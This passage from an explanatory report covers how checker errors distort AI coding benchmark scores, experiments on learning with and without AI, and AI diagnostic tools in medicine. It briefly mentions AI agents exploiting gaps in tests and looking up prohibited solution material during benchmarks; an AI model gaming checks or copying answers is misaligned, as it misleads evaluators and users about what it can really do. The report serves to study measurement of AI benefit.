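After the adjustment, the models' scores from the maintainers averaged 24.2 percentage points lower than their scores on the tests (standard error 2.7). Before the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. The two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. A little under half of the patches that passed were therefore not good enough to merge, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness with human work.

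The 68% comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% interval is wide, running from roughly 55% to 81%. Putting those values into the adjustment gives a gap of 16 to 30 points. The size of the gap is therefore less certain than the standard error implies, but there is little doubt that a gap exists.

Some of the patches that the maintainers rejected were clearly false accepts, because they didn't resolve the issue or broke other code. The maintainers rejected others for poor quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions. Whether a working but poorly written patch is a false accept depends on the success criterion. It is one if the user wanted a patch that the project would merge, but not if the user only wanted the bug fixed. Quality problems may also be easier to fix, since the researchers expect that better prompting would resolve many of them.

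The researchers also warn against treating the result as a limit on what the models could do. Each model got one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their patches after a review. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap applies to an earlier generation of models. The study found weak evidence that the gap was widening, with maintainers' acceptance rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. But that difference shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers included only models that were the best available at their release.

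The maintainers in this study looked at 31 patches that had *failed* the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This small check seems to contradict OpenAI, which had found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it audited.

The two figures come from different kinds of sample. OpenAI examined problems that a model kept failing, while the 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not selected for difficulty. The figures also count different things, because a patch can fail for good reason even on a problem with a flawed test. The one-in-27 figure comes from a small sample, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%.

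False rejects should also make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures because it writes fewer incorrect patches. Suppose 16 of 100 problems have tests that reject every correct patch, and the other tests work properly. A model that writes correct patches for half of the problems in each group will pass 42 and fail 58. Eight of those failures, or 14%, are false rejects. A model that writes correct patches for 95% of each group will fail about 20, and about 15 of those, or 75%, are false rejects.

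### How checker error changes the measured benefit

Suppose a group's true success rate is $p$. Let $a$ be the false-accept rate, the proportion of wrong results that pass, and let $b$ be the false-reject rate, the proportion of correct results that fail. Passes come from two places. Correct results make up $p$ of the total, and $1-b$ of them pass. Wrong results make up $1-p$, and $a$ of them pass. The observed success rate is therefore

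$$q = p(1-b) + (1-p)a$$

which rearranges to

$$q = a + p(1-a-b).$$

Now compare a group with the assistant, whose true success rate is $p_1$, with a group without it, whose rate is $p_0$. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for both, then the lone $a$ cancels when we subtract:

$$q_1 - q_0 = (1-a-b)(p_1-p_0)$$

The measured gain is the true gain multiplied by $1-a-b$. Say that 50% of programmers truly succeed without the assistant and 60% succeed with it, and that the tests pass 20% of wrong programs and fail 10% of correct ones. The observed rates are

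$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

and

$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.62.$$

A true gain of ten points is measured as seven. False accepts inflate both groups' scores, but they add more to the score of the group that makes more mistakes, which reduces the difference between the groups.

With these error rates, false accepts and false rejects balance when two-thirds of a group's results are correct (in general, when $p = a/(a+b)$). The observed score is too high below that point and too low above it. For example, a group that truly succeeds 90% of the time would score 83%. This is one way benchmark scores can stall while models continue to improve.

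The smaller gain is also harder to detect. Random variation in the scores stays about the same while the effect falls to 70% of its size, so an experiment needs about twice as many participants ($1/0.7^2 \approx 2$) to have the same chance of detecting it. If $a+b=1$, as with a coin toss ($a=b=0.5$), correct and wrong programs are equally likely to pass, and no number of participants will reveal a gain.

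The adjustment in the maintainers' study is a special case of the same formula. The maintainers are the checker, $b$ is 0.32 because they rejected 32% of the good human patches, and the researchers in effect set $a$ to zero. Then $q = 0.68p$, and dividing by 0.68 recovers $p$. If the maintainers sometimes accept bad patches, the true rate is lower than the adjusted score. With $a$ at 0.05, the average adjusted score would fall from 34% to about 29%, and the gap between maintainers and tests would grow by about five points.

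All this assumes the checker has the same error rates for both groups, which may not be true. An assistant that has memorized the name `edit_only` will help its users pass a test that other programmers fail with equally good code, so $b$ is lower in the assisted group. An assistant that has learned to exploit gaps in tests raises $a$ for that group. Either effect can make the measured gain larger than the true one.

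### Correcting the score with an audited sample

Experts can estimate the checker's errors by examining a sample of its verdicts, as long as they look at both passes and failures. If they audit only failures, they can find false rejects but not false passes, so the estimated success rate can rise but not fall. The reverse is true if they audit only passes. OpenAI's first audit concentrated on problems that a model often failed, and the maintainers mainly reviewed patches that had passed, so each study mostly provides evidence about one kind of error.

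Take the same example and suppose that each group has 1,000 programmers who each attempt one task. Among those with the assistant, 620 pass and 380 fail. If someone could examine all 1,000 programs, they would find this:

| Tests' verdict | Correct program | Wrong program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 540 | 80 | 620 |
| Fail | 60 | 320 | 380 |

The experts don't have time for that, so they examine 100 passing and 100 failing programs, chosen at random. They should find about 87 correct programs among the passes (540/620) and about 16 among the failures (60/380). Weighting each result by the size of its group gives the corrected rate:

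$$\hat{p} = 0.62 \times 0.87 + 0.38 \times 0.16 \approx 0.60$$

For the programmers without the assistant, 550 programs pass and 450 fail. The same kind of audit should find about 82 correct programs in 100 passes and 11 in 100 failures:

$$\hat{p} = 0.55 \times 0.82 + 0.45 \times 0.11 \approx 0.50$$

The estimated gain is again ten points. Because the experts audited each group separately, the correction works even if the tests make different errors for the two groups.

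The price is precision. The uncorrected gain of seven points has a 95% interval of about 3 to 11 points, while the corrected gain of ten has an interval of about 2 to 18, because the audits are small. Larger audits narrow it. Researchers who are confident that the errors are equal can instead estimate $a$ and $b$ once and solve the formula for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

This needs fewer expert hours, but it brings back the assumption of equal errors.

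Both methods also rely on the experts being right. The maintainers rejected 32% of patches that had already been merged, which shows how much expert judgement can vary, at least on whether a patch is good enough. Experts would probably agree more often on a narrower question, such as whether a function returns the correct totals. They should not be told which group a program came from.

### Grading whether a maintainer would merge the change

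Another approach is to build a better checker. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tries to measure whether a project's maintainer would merge a patch. The researchers work at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are *blockers*, meaning that a maintainer would refuse a patch for failing one, and the others measure quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets a weighted score for all the criteria it meets.

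Tests are only one of the ways in which FrontierCode checks these criteria:

| What the graders check | How they check it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | Run hidden tests on the patched code |
| Does it solve a problem that has many valid solutions? | Have a language model adapt the tests or the code so that names and wording match, then run the tests |
| Does the project still build, and does existing behaviour survive? | Run the project's own commands and look for errors |
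| Do the tests written by the agent detect the bug? | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does the patch leave unrelated code alone? | Limit which files it may touch and how many lines it may change, sometimes with a language model judging where the changes fall |
| Is the code readable and in keeping with the project's style? | Have a language model review the changes against written instructions |

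Adapting the tests directly addresses the `get_annotation` problem, since a good patch no longer fails because it uses a different name. But it also gives a language model some control over the checker, and a careless adaptation could let a wrong patch pass.

Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author checks for both kinds of checker error. The author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer and tries to get a bad patch to pass, which would expose a false accept. The author then writes a valid patch that differs from the reference solution, and if it fails, the criteria are too rigid. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over earlier benchmarks, but they define it differently in two places, in one as a lower false-accept rate than SWE-Bench Pro's and in the other as a reduction in misclassifications of both kinds compared with other leading benchmarks. In either case, the benchmark's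 developers measured the improvement themselves.

Cognition released a harder version in October 2026, described in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). It draws on 55% more repositories and has 43% more blockers. It also puts more weight on *thoroughness*, which means meeting requirements that a programmer should be able to infer from the request and the surrounding code. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in similar code, a thorough programmer fixes both. Tests for such requirements are close to the "wide tests" that OpenAI counted as a flaw. The difference is whether a programmer could reasonably infer the extra requirement, which takes human judgement to decide.

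The borrowed solutions needed checking as well as the tests. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the original project's patch. An AI agent auditing one of those patches found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project's maintainers.

The scores below come from Cognition, except those for Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) took those two from the comparison that Anthropic published with its new models on 9 November.

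| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | – | 41.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 (Meta) | 47.0% | 24.3% |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 43.9% | 19.3% |
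| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The proportion of the model's patches that clear every blocker must be at least as high as its score of 49.1%, and is probably higher, because patches that clear them can still lose marks for quality. The score is therefore not the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition publishes a pass rate separately. The comparison is also not entirely even, because Carbon ran at a medium reasoning setting and Fable at a very high one, as Franzen reports, whereas Cognition's table shows each model at its best setting.

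Small differences near the top may not mean much. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* includes an outside implementation of FrontierCode 2.0 with 132 tasks, so the standard error of a score near 50% could be as large as four points. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but the 3.6-point gap between Fable and Opus is still narrow. Artificial Analysis also gives zero to attempts in which the agent looked up prohibited solution material, so copying an answer doesn't count as success.

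Cognition has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells a coding agent and its own model, SWE-2, is in the table. However, SWE-2 fell from third to sixth in the new version, among the eight models tested on both versions. A more basic uncertainty is how far the criteria reflect one maintainer's preferences. Writing the criteria down in advance makes grading more consistent than asking a maintainer afresh each time, but another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers.

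A task from the first version shows how strict a blocker can be. The model had to create a function for printing warnings in a C++ project and use it for every warning. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of a longer warning and printed the rest the old way. The output is identical, so a behavioural test would pass. The maintainer made this a blocker because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. That is a sensible reason to refuse the patch, and the attempt scores zero. But a programmer using the model would already have most of the patch written, and could point out the remaining lines and ask for another version.

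## Exam scores with and without the AI

When a programmer gets a correct patch from an assistant, it rarely matters who wrote it. Teachers, however, set homework so that students can later solve similar problems alone, not because anyone needs the solutions.

Studies of learning therefore use three different scores:

| Score | When researchers measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | While the person has the AI | How good the person's work is with the AI's help |
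| Immediate unaided | Just after the AI is taken away | What the person can do alone at the end of the session |
| Delayed unaided | Days or weeks later, still without the AI | How much the person has kept |

Each still needs a comparison with similar people who never had the AI.

In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) relates the assisted and unaided scores to an older distinction in psychology between *performance*, which is what someone can do during practice, and *learning*, which is change that lasts after a delay and carries over to new conditions. Either can improve without the other. Practice that feels hard often teaches more, because people learn partly by recalling facts and correcting mistakes. An assistant that does this work makes practice go more smoothly but may make it teach less.

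*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports an experiment in a course on proofs, in which 75 randomly chosen students got access to AI chatbots earlier than 78 others. While only the first group had access, its students scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 69.95, against 71.52 for the others, a difference well within what chance could produce. Anyone who looked only at the homework scores would have concluded that the chatbots were helping students learn.

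### When the assisted score is the right one

Sometimes an unaided test measures a skill that the person has no use for. A shop owner who gets a supplier's letter in Portuguese needs an accurate translation. If she will always have the AI to translate, it doesn't matter that she still can't read Portuguese, and the assisted score is the right measure of benefit.

In many jobs, it is less clear whether the score with or without the AI is the better measure. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants wrote an email about a problem at work, some of them with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant and asked everyone to summarize the problem's root cause, as if their boss had asked before reading the email. The assisted score is a fair measure of the email, which is the product, but an employee who can't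 explain her own email may have trouble in a later meeting about it.

Unaided skill also matters when the user has to catch the AI's mistakes. A programmer who always works with an assistant may still need to know why a piece of code fails. The choice of score also depends on more than whether someone is a student or a worker. Fan points out that a professional learning an unfamiliar programming library is still building that skill.

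### Experiments in which unaided scores fell

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a study of high-school maths classes in Turkey. Nearly a thousand pupils worked on practice problems with either no AI or one of two tutors built on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT, while GPT Tutor gave teacher-designed hints and withheld direct solutions.

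Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. The pupils then took an exam with no AI. Compared with pupils who had practised without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. Bastani and colleagues concluded that pupils had used GPT Base as a "crutch".

Pupils who used GPT Tutor more than doubled their practice grades, but their exam scores were not detectably higher than those of pupils who had practised alone. This result is usually presented as good news because the safeguards largely removed the harm. It is also the clearest warning against using assisted scores to measure learning.

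Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested adults on fractions. In the first experiment, 354 people had 12 problems to solve, either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve. People in the AI condition solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group.

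Part of that gap probably came from a flaw in how the researchers excluded participants. To remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed many of the weakest members of the control group, but such people could stay in the AI group by copying GPT-5's answers. Exclusions, including those for failed attention checks, removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group.

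Liu and colleagues pointed out this problem and ran a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems alone, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The unaided solve rate was 71% for people who had previously had AI access and 77% for those who hadn't. The AI group's score rose much more from the first experiment than the control group's did, as we would expect if people who couldn't do fractions had pulled it down the first time. The six-point gap between the groups has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 12 points.

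The paper's claim about persistence also became weaker. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the control group. In the second, the rates were 10% and 7%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Both tests measured unaided performance minutes after practice. They don't show that anyone lost a skill. The control group had just solved a series of fraction problems by themselves, and many people in the AI group had not, so the gap may only reflect missed practice.

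To study people learning something new at work, Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. The Decoder reports that the control group had documentation and web search. The others also had an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group averaged 50% on the exam and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, where the research was done. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the control group's score, though news reports often call it "17% lower". With only 52 people, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 30 points. The largest difference was on debugging questions, which counts against the argument that programmers can leave the coding to an assistant and just check the results. The tasks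 took about 23 minutes with the assistant and 25 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Experiments in which unaided scores rose

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. One group could use any AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open. The other group had Google, Wikipedia and the college library's website. About 70% of those who could use AI did.

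Everyone then took a short test without any resources, and came back about a week later for another test and essay that they hadn't known about:

| Outcome | Effect of AI access (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First essay, written with AI available | 0.34 | 0.024 |
| Test straight afterwards, unaided | 0.28 | 0.021 |
| Test a week later, unaided | 0.21 | 0.068 |
| Essay a week later, unaided | 0.24 | 0.083 |

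Students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test and 3.9 points higher on the second, delayed test. The delayed result is reasonable but not strong evidence of a lasting gain, because it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.44 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely the control group's results were spread.

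Cheating may account for some of the immediate gain. Students who'd had AI access broke the rules of the first test more often than the control group, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of the effect. Leaving out everyone who admitted breaking the rules reduces the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so cheating didn't affect the delayed score, though that result is less certain.

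The students judged the AI's effects poorly. Those with AI access scored higher on the first test but did not rate their knowledge higher. Those without access guessed a week later that AI would have raised their test score by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) also found a gain, in a much larger trial of 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes continued as usual, and the others used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their lessons for eight weeks. In a typical lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned.

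On a maths test at the end of the trial, the Gemini classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher than the classes without it, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.49. That gain would move a middle-ranked pupil to about the 60th percentile. Google makes Gemini, but an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. According to the trial's registration, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (Khawar, Ogando Portela and Valdes Aspillaga, 2026), the same teachers taught both kinds of class, so the gain can't be due to better teachers.

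The gain could be partly due to better lessons. The study compared carefully structured lessons that used Gemini with ordinary teaching, and Google & Fab AI say that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's. Giving the other classes the same structure with a printed worksheet would have helped to separate Gemini's effect from that of the lesson structure. Pupils who started stronger gained more. If that relationship is linear, a pupil one standard deviation below average gained only about 0.06.

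Neither the Turkish exam nor the Sierra Leone exam measured what pupils remembered months later. Few studies test people after a longer delay, and their results are mixed. Fan describes an experiment by Barcaui with 120 participants, in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 points lower than a traditional-study group on a surprise test 45 days later. Contractor and Reyes describe an experiment with 69 novice programmers aged 10 to 17. The AI group did no better on an immediate test but scored 0.41 standard deviations higher on code modification a week later, though this difference was only marginally significant.

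### Which explanations fit the experiments

Contractor and Reyes collected 14 other experiments that compared students with and without AI on unaided tests. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 standard deviations (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), so harm is not the typical result.

However, the average covers only students, so it excludes the fractions experiments and the one with software engineers, which found losses. Small studies with positive results may also be easier to publish, and Fan notes that a separate meta-analysis of AI in maths education found substantial publication bias. The individual estimates range from −0.19 to 0.86, so it is more useful to ask why they differ so much.

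The most popular explanation is that people learn when they ask the AI to explain things, but not when they ask it for answers. InfoQ (2026) reports that among the engineers learning Trio, those who asked conceptual questions scored 65% or higher on the quiz, while those who had the AI write their code scored below 40%. In the second fractions experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%.

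But people chose these approaches themselves, and the fractions experiment shows how much that can matter. The 37 people who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the control group. Neither group got help from an AI, so the 12-point difference must come from chance or from the kind of person who ignores an AI when offered one. The two groups had not differed significantly on the easy problems at the start.

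The corresponding evidence from Middlebury is even thinner. Students who had AI write for them submitted much better essays at first (1.50 standard deviations above the control group) and slightly worse ones a week later (−0.14). Based on the chat logs, a research assistant put only seven students in this category, and a language model put 18.

Experiments that randomly assign people to different ways of using AI are more informative. These five, all from the collection by Contractor and Reyes, tested a freer and a more guided or restricted version against no AI. The figures are effects on unaided tests, in standard deviations:

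| Learners | Freer use | Guided or restricted use | What the restriction or guidance was |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-school maths pupils, Turkey | −0.19 | −0.01 | The tutor withheld answers |
| Programming students, Munich | −0.01 | −0.07 | A tutor designed to support learning |
| Students learning Esperanto, Nottingham | 0.04 | −0.12 | Written advice on using ChatGPT to learn |
| Undergraduates studying construction engineering | 0.09 | 0.86 | A structured way of writing prompts |
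| Economics students, Berlin | 0.34 | 0.13 | No AI for the first ten minutes |

(The −0.19 in the first row is the 17% fall from the Turkish exam. It comes to about five marks out of 100.)

Exam scores were better with guidance or restriction in two of the five experiments and worse in three, although some of these differences are small enough to be chance. Contractor and Reyes give a more favourable count, with steering students towards learning raising scores in four of six experiments. They leave out the Berlin experiment, which changed when students could use the AI rather than how, and include two others with gains of 0.13 to 0.22. On either count, a tool designed for learning doesn't reliably increase it. The Nottingham result is especially hard to reconcile with the popular explanation, because the advice led students to paste fewer questions into ChatGPT but didn't improve their exam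 scores.

Students who use AI may also learn less simply because they finish sooner and study less. The Middlebury experiment kept study time at about 33 minutes for both groups and found a gain. Outside the laboratory, students can stop when the homework is done. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Strömberg and colleagues of 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. Contractor and Reyes add that the losses were concentrated among students who finished their homework fastest, and that AI users who spent as much time on it as other students scored just as well in exams.

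Data from ALEKS, an online maths platform, show a similar pattern on a larger scale. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. Their odds of answering word problems correctly, again relative to graph problems, fell by 25% on supervised tests but rose by 85% on unsupervised tests.

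A 25% fall in the odds would take a student only from 70% correct to about 64%, and the 95% interval for the fall in odds runs from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed who was using AI, but it is hard to think of a reason other than AI use why scores on the same kind of problem would fall under supervision and rise without it.

However, time spent on the tasks can't fully explain the lower scores. The engineers with an assistant spent almost as long on their tasks as the control group but scored 17 points lower on the quiz.

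The meaning of a result depends most on what the AI is compared with. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a trial with 165 British pupils that compared LearnLM, a Google tutoring model supervised by human tutors, with pre-written hints and with human tutors working alone. An effect of zero would be impressive if the comparison were a human tutor, but a failure if it were no help at all, so Contractor and Reyes left such trials out of their average. The comparison condition doesn't explain why the Middlebury students gained and the engineers lost, though, since both control groups could search the web.

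Participants in those two experiments also had different goals. The researchers at Middlebury told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct test answer. The engineers had to finish their programming tasks as quickly as possible. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a student hands over her essay when the AI's version is good enough compared with her own, but is less willing to do so the more she values the knowledge. The model fits the contrast well, but neither experiment varied the goal, and the Nottingham students gained nothing even though they also had an incentive to do well in their exam. No single explanation accounts for all the results. The evidence best supports the view that AI helps when people keep doing the thinking that the later test requires, but researchers don't yet have a dependable way of getting them to do it.

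### When good assisted scores go with poor unaided scores

All these experiments compare group averages. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, also asked whether the people who do best with AI are those who do best without it. They used Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. Participants finished one game with help from GPT-5.5, which had access to the best move at every turn and would reveal it on request. They then finished two similar games alone.

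Assisted and unaided scores had a correlation of −0.307 among the 97 players who completed every game. The relationship is easier to see when the players are divided into those who did well and those who did badly:

| | Did well without the AI | Did badly without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Did well with the AI | 11 | 18 |
| Did badly with the AI | 45 | 23 |

Of the 29 people who did well with the AI, 38% also did well alone, compared with 66% of the 68 who did badly with it. Normally we would expect good players to do well in both, but in this experiment, choosing people with high assisted scores would have found good players less often than choosing at random.

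A likely reason is that the assisted score partly measured how often players asked for the answer. The more often players asked for moves, the better they did in the assisted game and the worse they did in the later ones. One participant opened with "where?!" and then sent a series of messages that just said "now?". This participant narrowly won, but did poorly in both unaided games. Players who explained their own thinking to the AI did no better in the assisted game, but did better in the later ones.

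The negative correlation among AI users does not show that AI made people worse at Othello on average. Li and colleagues had another 100 people play all three games without AI. In the games that both groups played unaided, the AI group did slightly better on average, by 0.25 discs out of 64 (95% interval −0.58 to 1.09).

The average score and its correlation with how people use the AI also don't show whether asking for answers hurts anyone. Suppose people who never have AI average 28 discs. If everyone starts out equally able, asking the AI for moves might lower a player's later score to 26, while reasoning aloud might raise it to 30. Alternatively, the AI might have no effect on learning, and the players who ask for moves might be the ones who would have scored 26 anyway. The average and the correlation could be identical in both cases, but changing how people use the AI would help only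 in the first.

Li and colleagues tried to rule out prior skill as the explanation by checking how skilled players were before the AI became available. Skill did not explain the pattern, but their measures of it barely predicted later scores, even among people who never had AI. Settling the question would require randomly assigning some players to explain their thinking.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closer by randomly varying the number of points deducted for help. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with or without a simulated AI that revealed part of the solution for a small deduction, and then alone again. The first stage makes it possible to tell whether people lost skill or just gained less.

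People who had used the AI improved less between the first and last stages. Those with no AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The evidence is weak, since even the difference between no AI and cheap AI was significant only at the 10% level in a one-sided test, and the groups ended up equally accurate. But the order is what we would expect if easy answers replace practice. Predictions of the final score based on the middle stage were also too high for people who had used the AI and too low for those who hadn't.

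## Correct diagnoses and what follows from them

Patients want a correct diagnosis so that they can get the right treatment and recover. A correct answer from an AI tool leads to recovery only if someone accepts it, the treatment changes because of it, and the new treatment works better than the old one. Researchers mostly measure success at the early steps, since they can often check a diagnosis within days but may have to wait years to see a change in health.

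### How researchers decide that a diagnosis is correct

Medical researchers check a diagnosis against a *reference standard*. This can be an answer key for a written case, a further test such as a biopsy (in which a pathologist examines a tissue sample), or a record of what later happened to the patient.

Written cases are the cheapest to use. For Bean and colleagues' study, doctors wrote ten scenarios and an answer key. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The doctors revised each scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Participants counted as correct if they named at least one of the relevant conditions listed in the key.

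An answer key like this records what doctors agree on, so it can't show that they are wrong. Revising cases until everyone agrees also removes the borderline ones, where real patients may most need help. Because one match is enough, naming six conditions gives a person a better chance of scoring than naming one.

A biopsy gives a firmer answer, but doctors rarely take one from a patient whose first test was clear. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a cancer, and an AI tool flags 80 of them along with 90 healthy people. Everyone it flags has a biopsy. So do 83 of the 830 people it clears, chosen at random:

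| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, biopsy | 80 | 90 |
| Cleared, biopsy | 2 | 81 |
| Cleared, no biopsy | 18 | 729 |

Among people who had biopsies, the tool found 80 of 82 cancers (98%), but its true *sensitivity*, the share of all cancers that it finds, is only 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of healthy people it clears, is 90% overall but only 47% (81 of 171) among people who had biopsies. Counting each of the 83 biopsies of cleared people ten times, so that they represent all 830 cleared people, corrects both figures, much as auditing a sample of failing programs corrects a test suite's score. In practice, though, doctors usually biopsy the people they are worried about, so the sample isn't random.

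Some patients don't get the reference test because policy allows doctors to skip it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look inside the bowel for growths called polyps. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance for the health service in England, describes two policies that reduce laboratory work. The English screening programme lets doctors remove and discard certain small, harmless-looking polyps. European guidance lets doctors leave certain tiny polyps in place if they are confident that these aren't precancerous. If an AI tool contributed to a wrong judgement about such a polyp, no laboratory result would reveal it.

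Some missed cases come to light later. In breast screening, researchers count *interval cancers*, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. But a missed cancer that still causes no symptoms when the count ends looks the same in the data as a correct all-clear.

### From the AI's answer to a person's decision

In Bean and colleagues' study, members of the public using AI models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, far less often than the models did alone. In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model. In at least a third of all conversations, the model mentioned a relevant condition but the user left it out of their final answer.

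Part of the problem was that users gave the chatbot incomplete information. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them, the user began by giving only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

Users also struggled to choose between the chatbot's suggestions. Each conversation included an average of 2.21 suggested conditions, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random. The advice could also be inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

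The models were less accurate about what to do next. On their own, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people chose it about 43% of the time with or without a chatbot.

Bean and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, and first released the results in April 2025. A newer model might fix part of the problem by asking for the missing symptoms, but only a test with real users could confirm this. Simulated participants scored higher than real people, and the two sets of scores were only weakly related.

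In early studies, doctors gained little from AI assistance, even though they know which details matter and so should find it easier to use a model's knowledge. In *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning* (2024), a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with a language model did only marginally better on diagnostic problems than physicians without one. Bean and colleagues note that both groups did worse than the model alone. They also describe an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and the AI alone again did best.

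In the more recent NOHARM trial, physicians did perform better with access to AI. The difference from the earlier trial's result may be due to the stronger model, the different task, or doctors' greater experience with chatbots. Like the earlier trial, NOHARM couldn't show whether any patient would have been healthier.

### From better decisions to better health

The best evidence on what follows a correct diagnosis comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior colleague to consult. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and flag possible mistakes. An earlier version gave advice only when the officer asked for it.

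Michigan Public (2026) describes a case in which a correct diagnosis led to treatment. A clinical officer listening to an infant's chest heard a sound that suggested a heart defect. She says she would have missed it on any other day, and credits the tool with helping her. A specialist confirmed the defect and started the child on medication.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics and reports that clinicians with the AI tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results describe the visits, but patients' health afterwards doesn't always match the quality of the visit.

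A randomised trial, published in June 2026, followed patients after they went home. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means that the outcome was more common with the AI:

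| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
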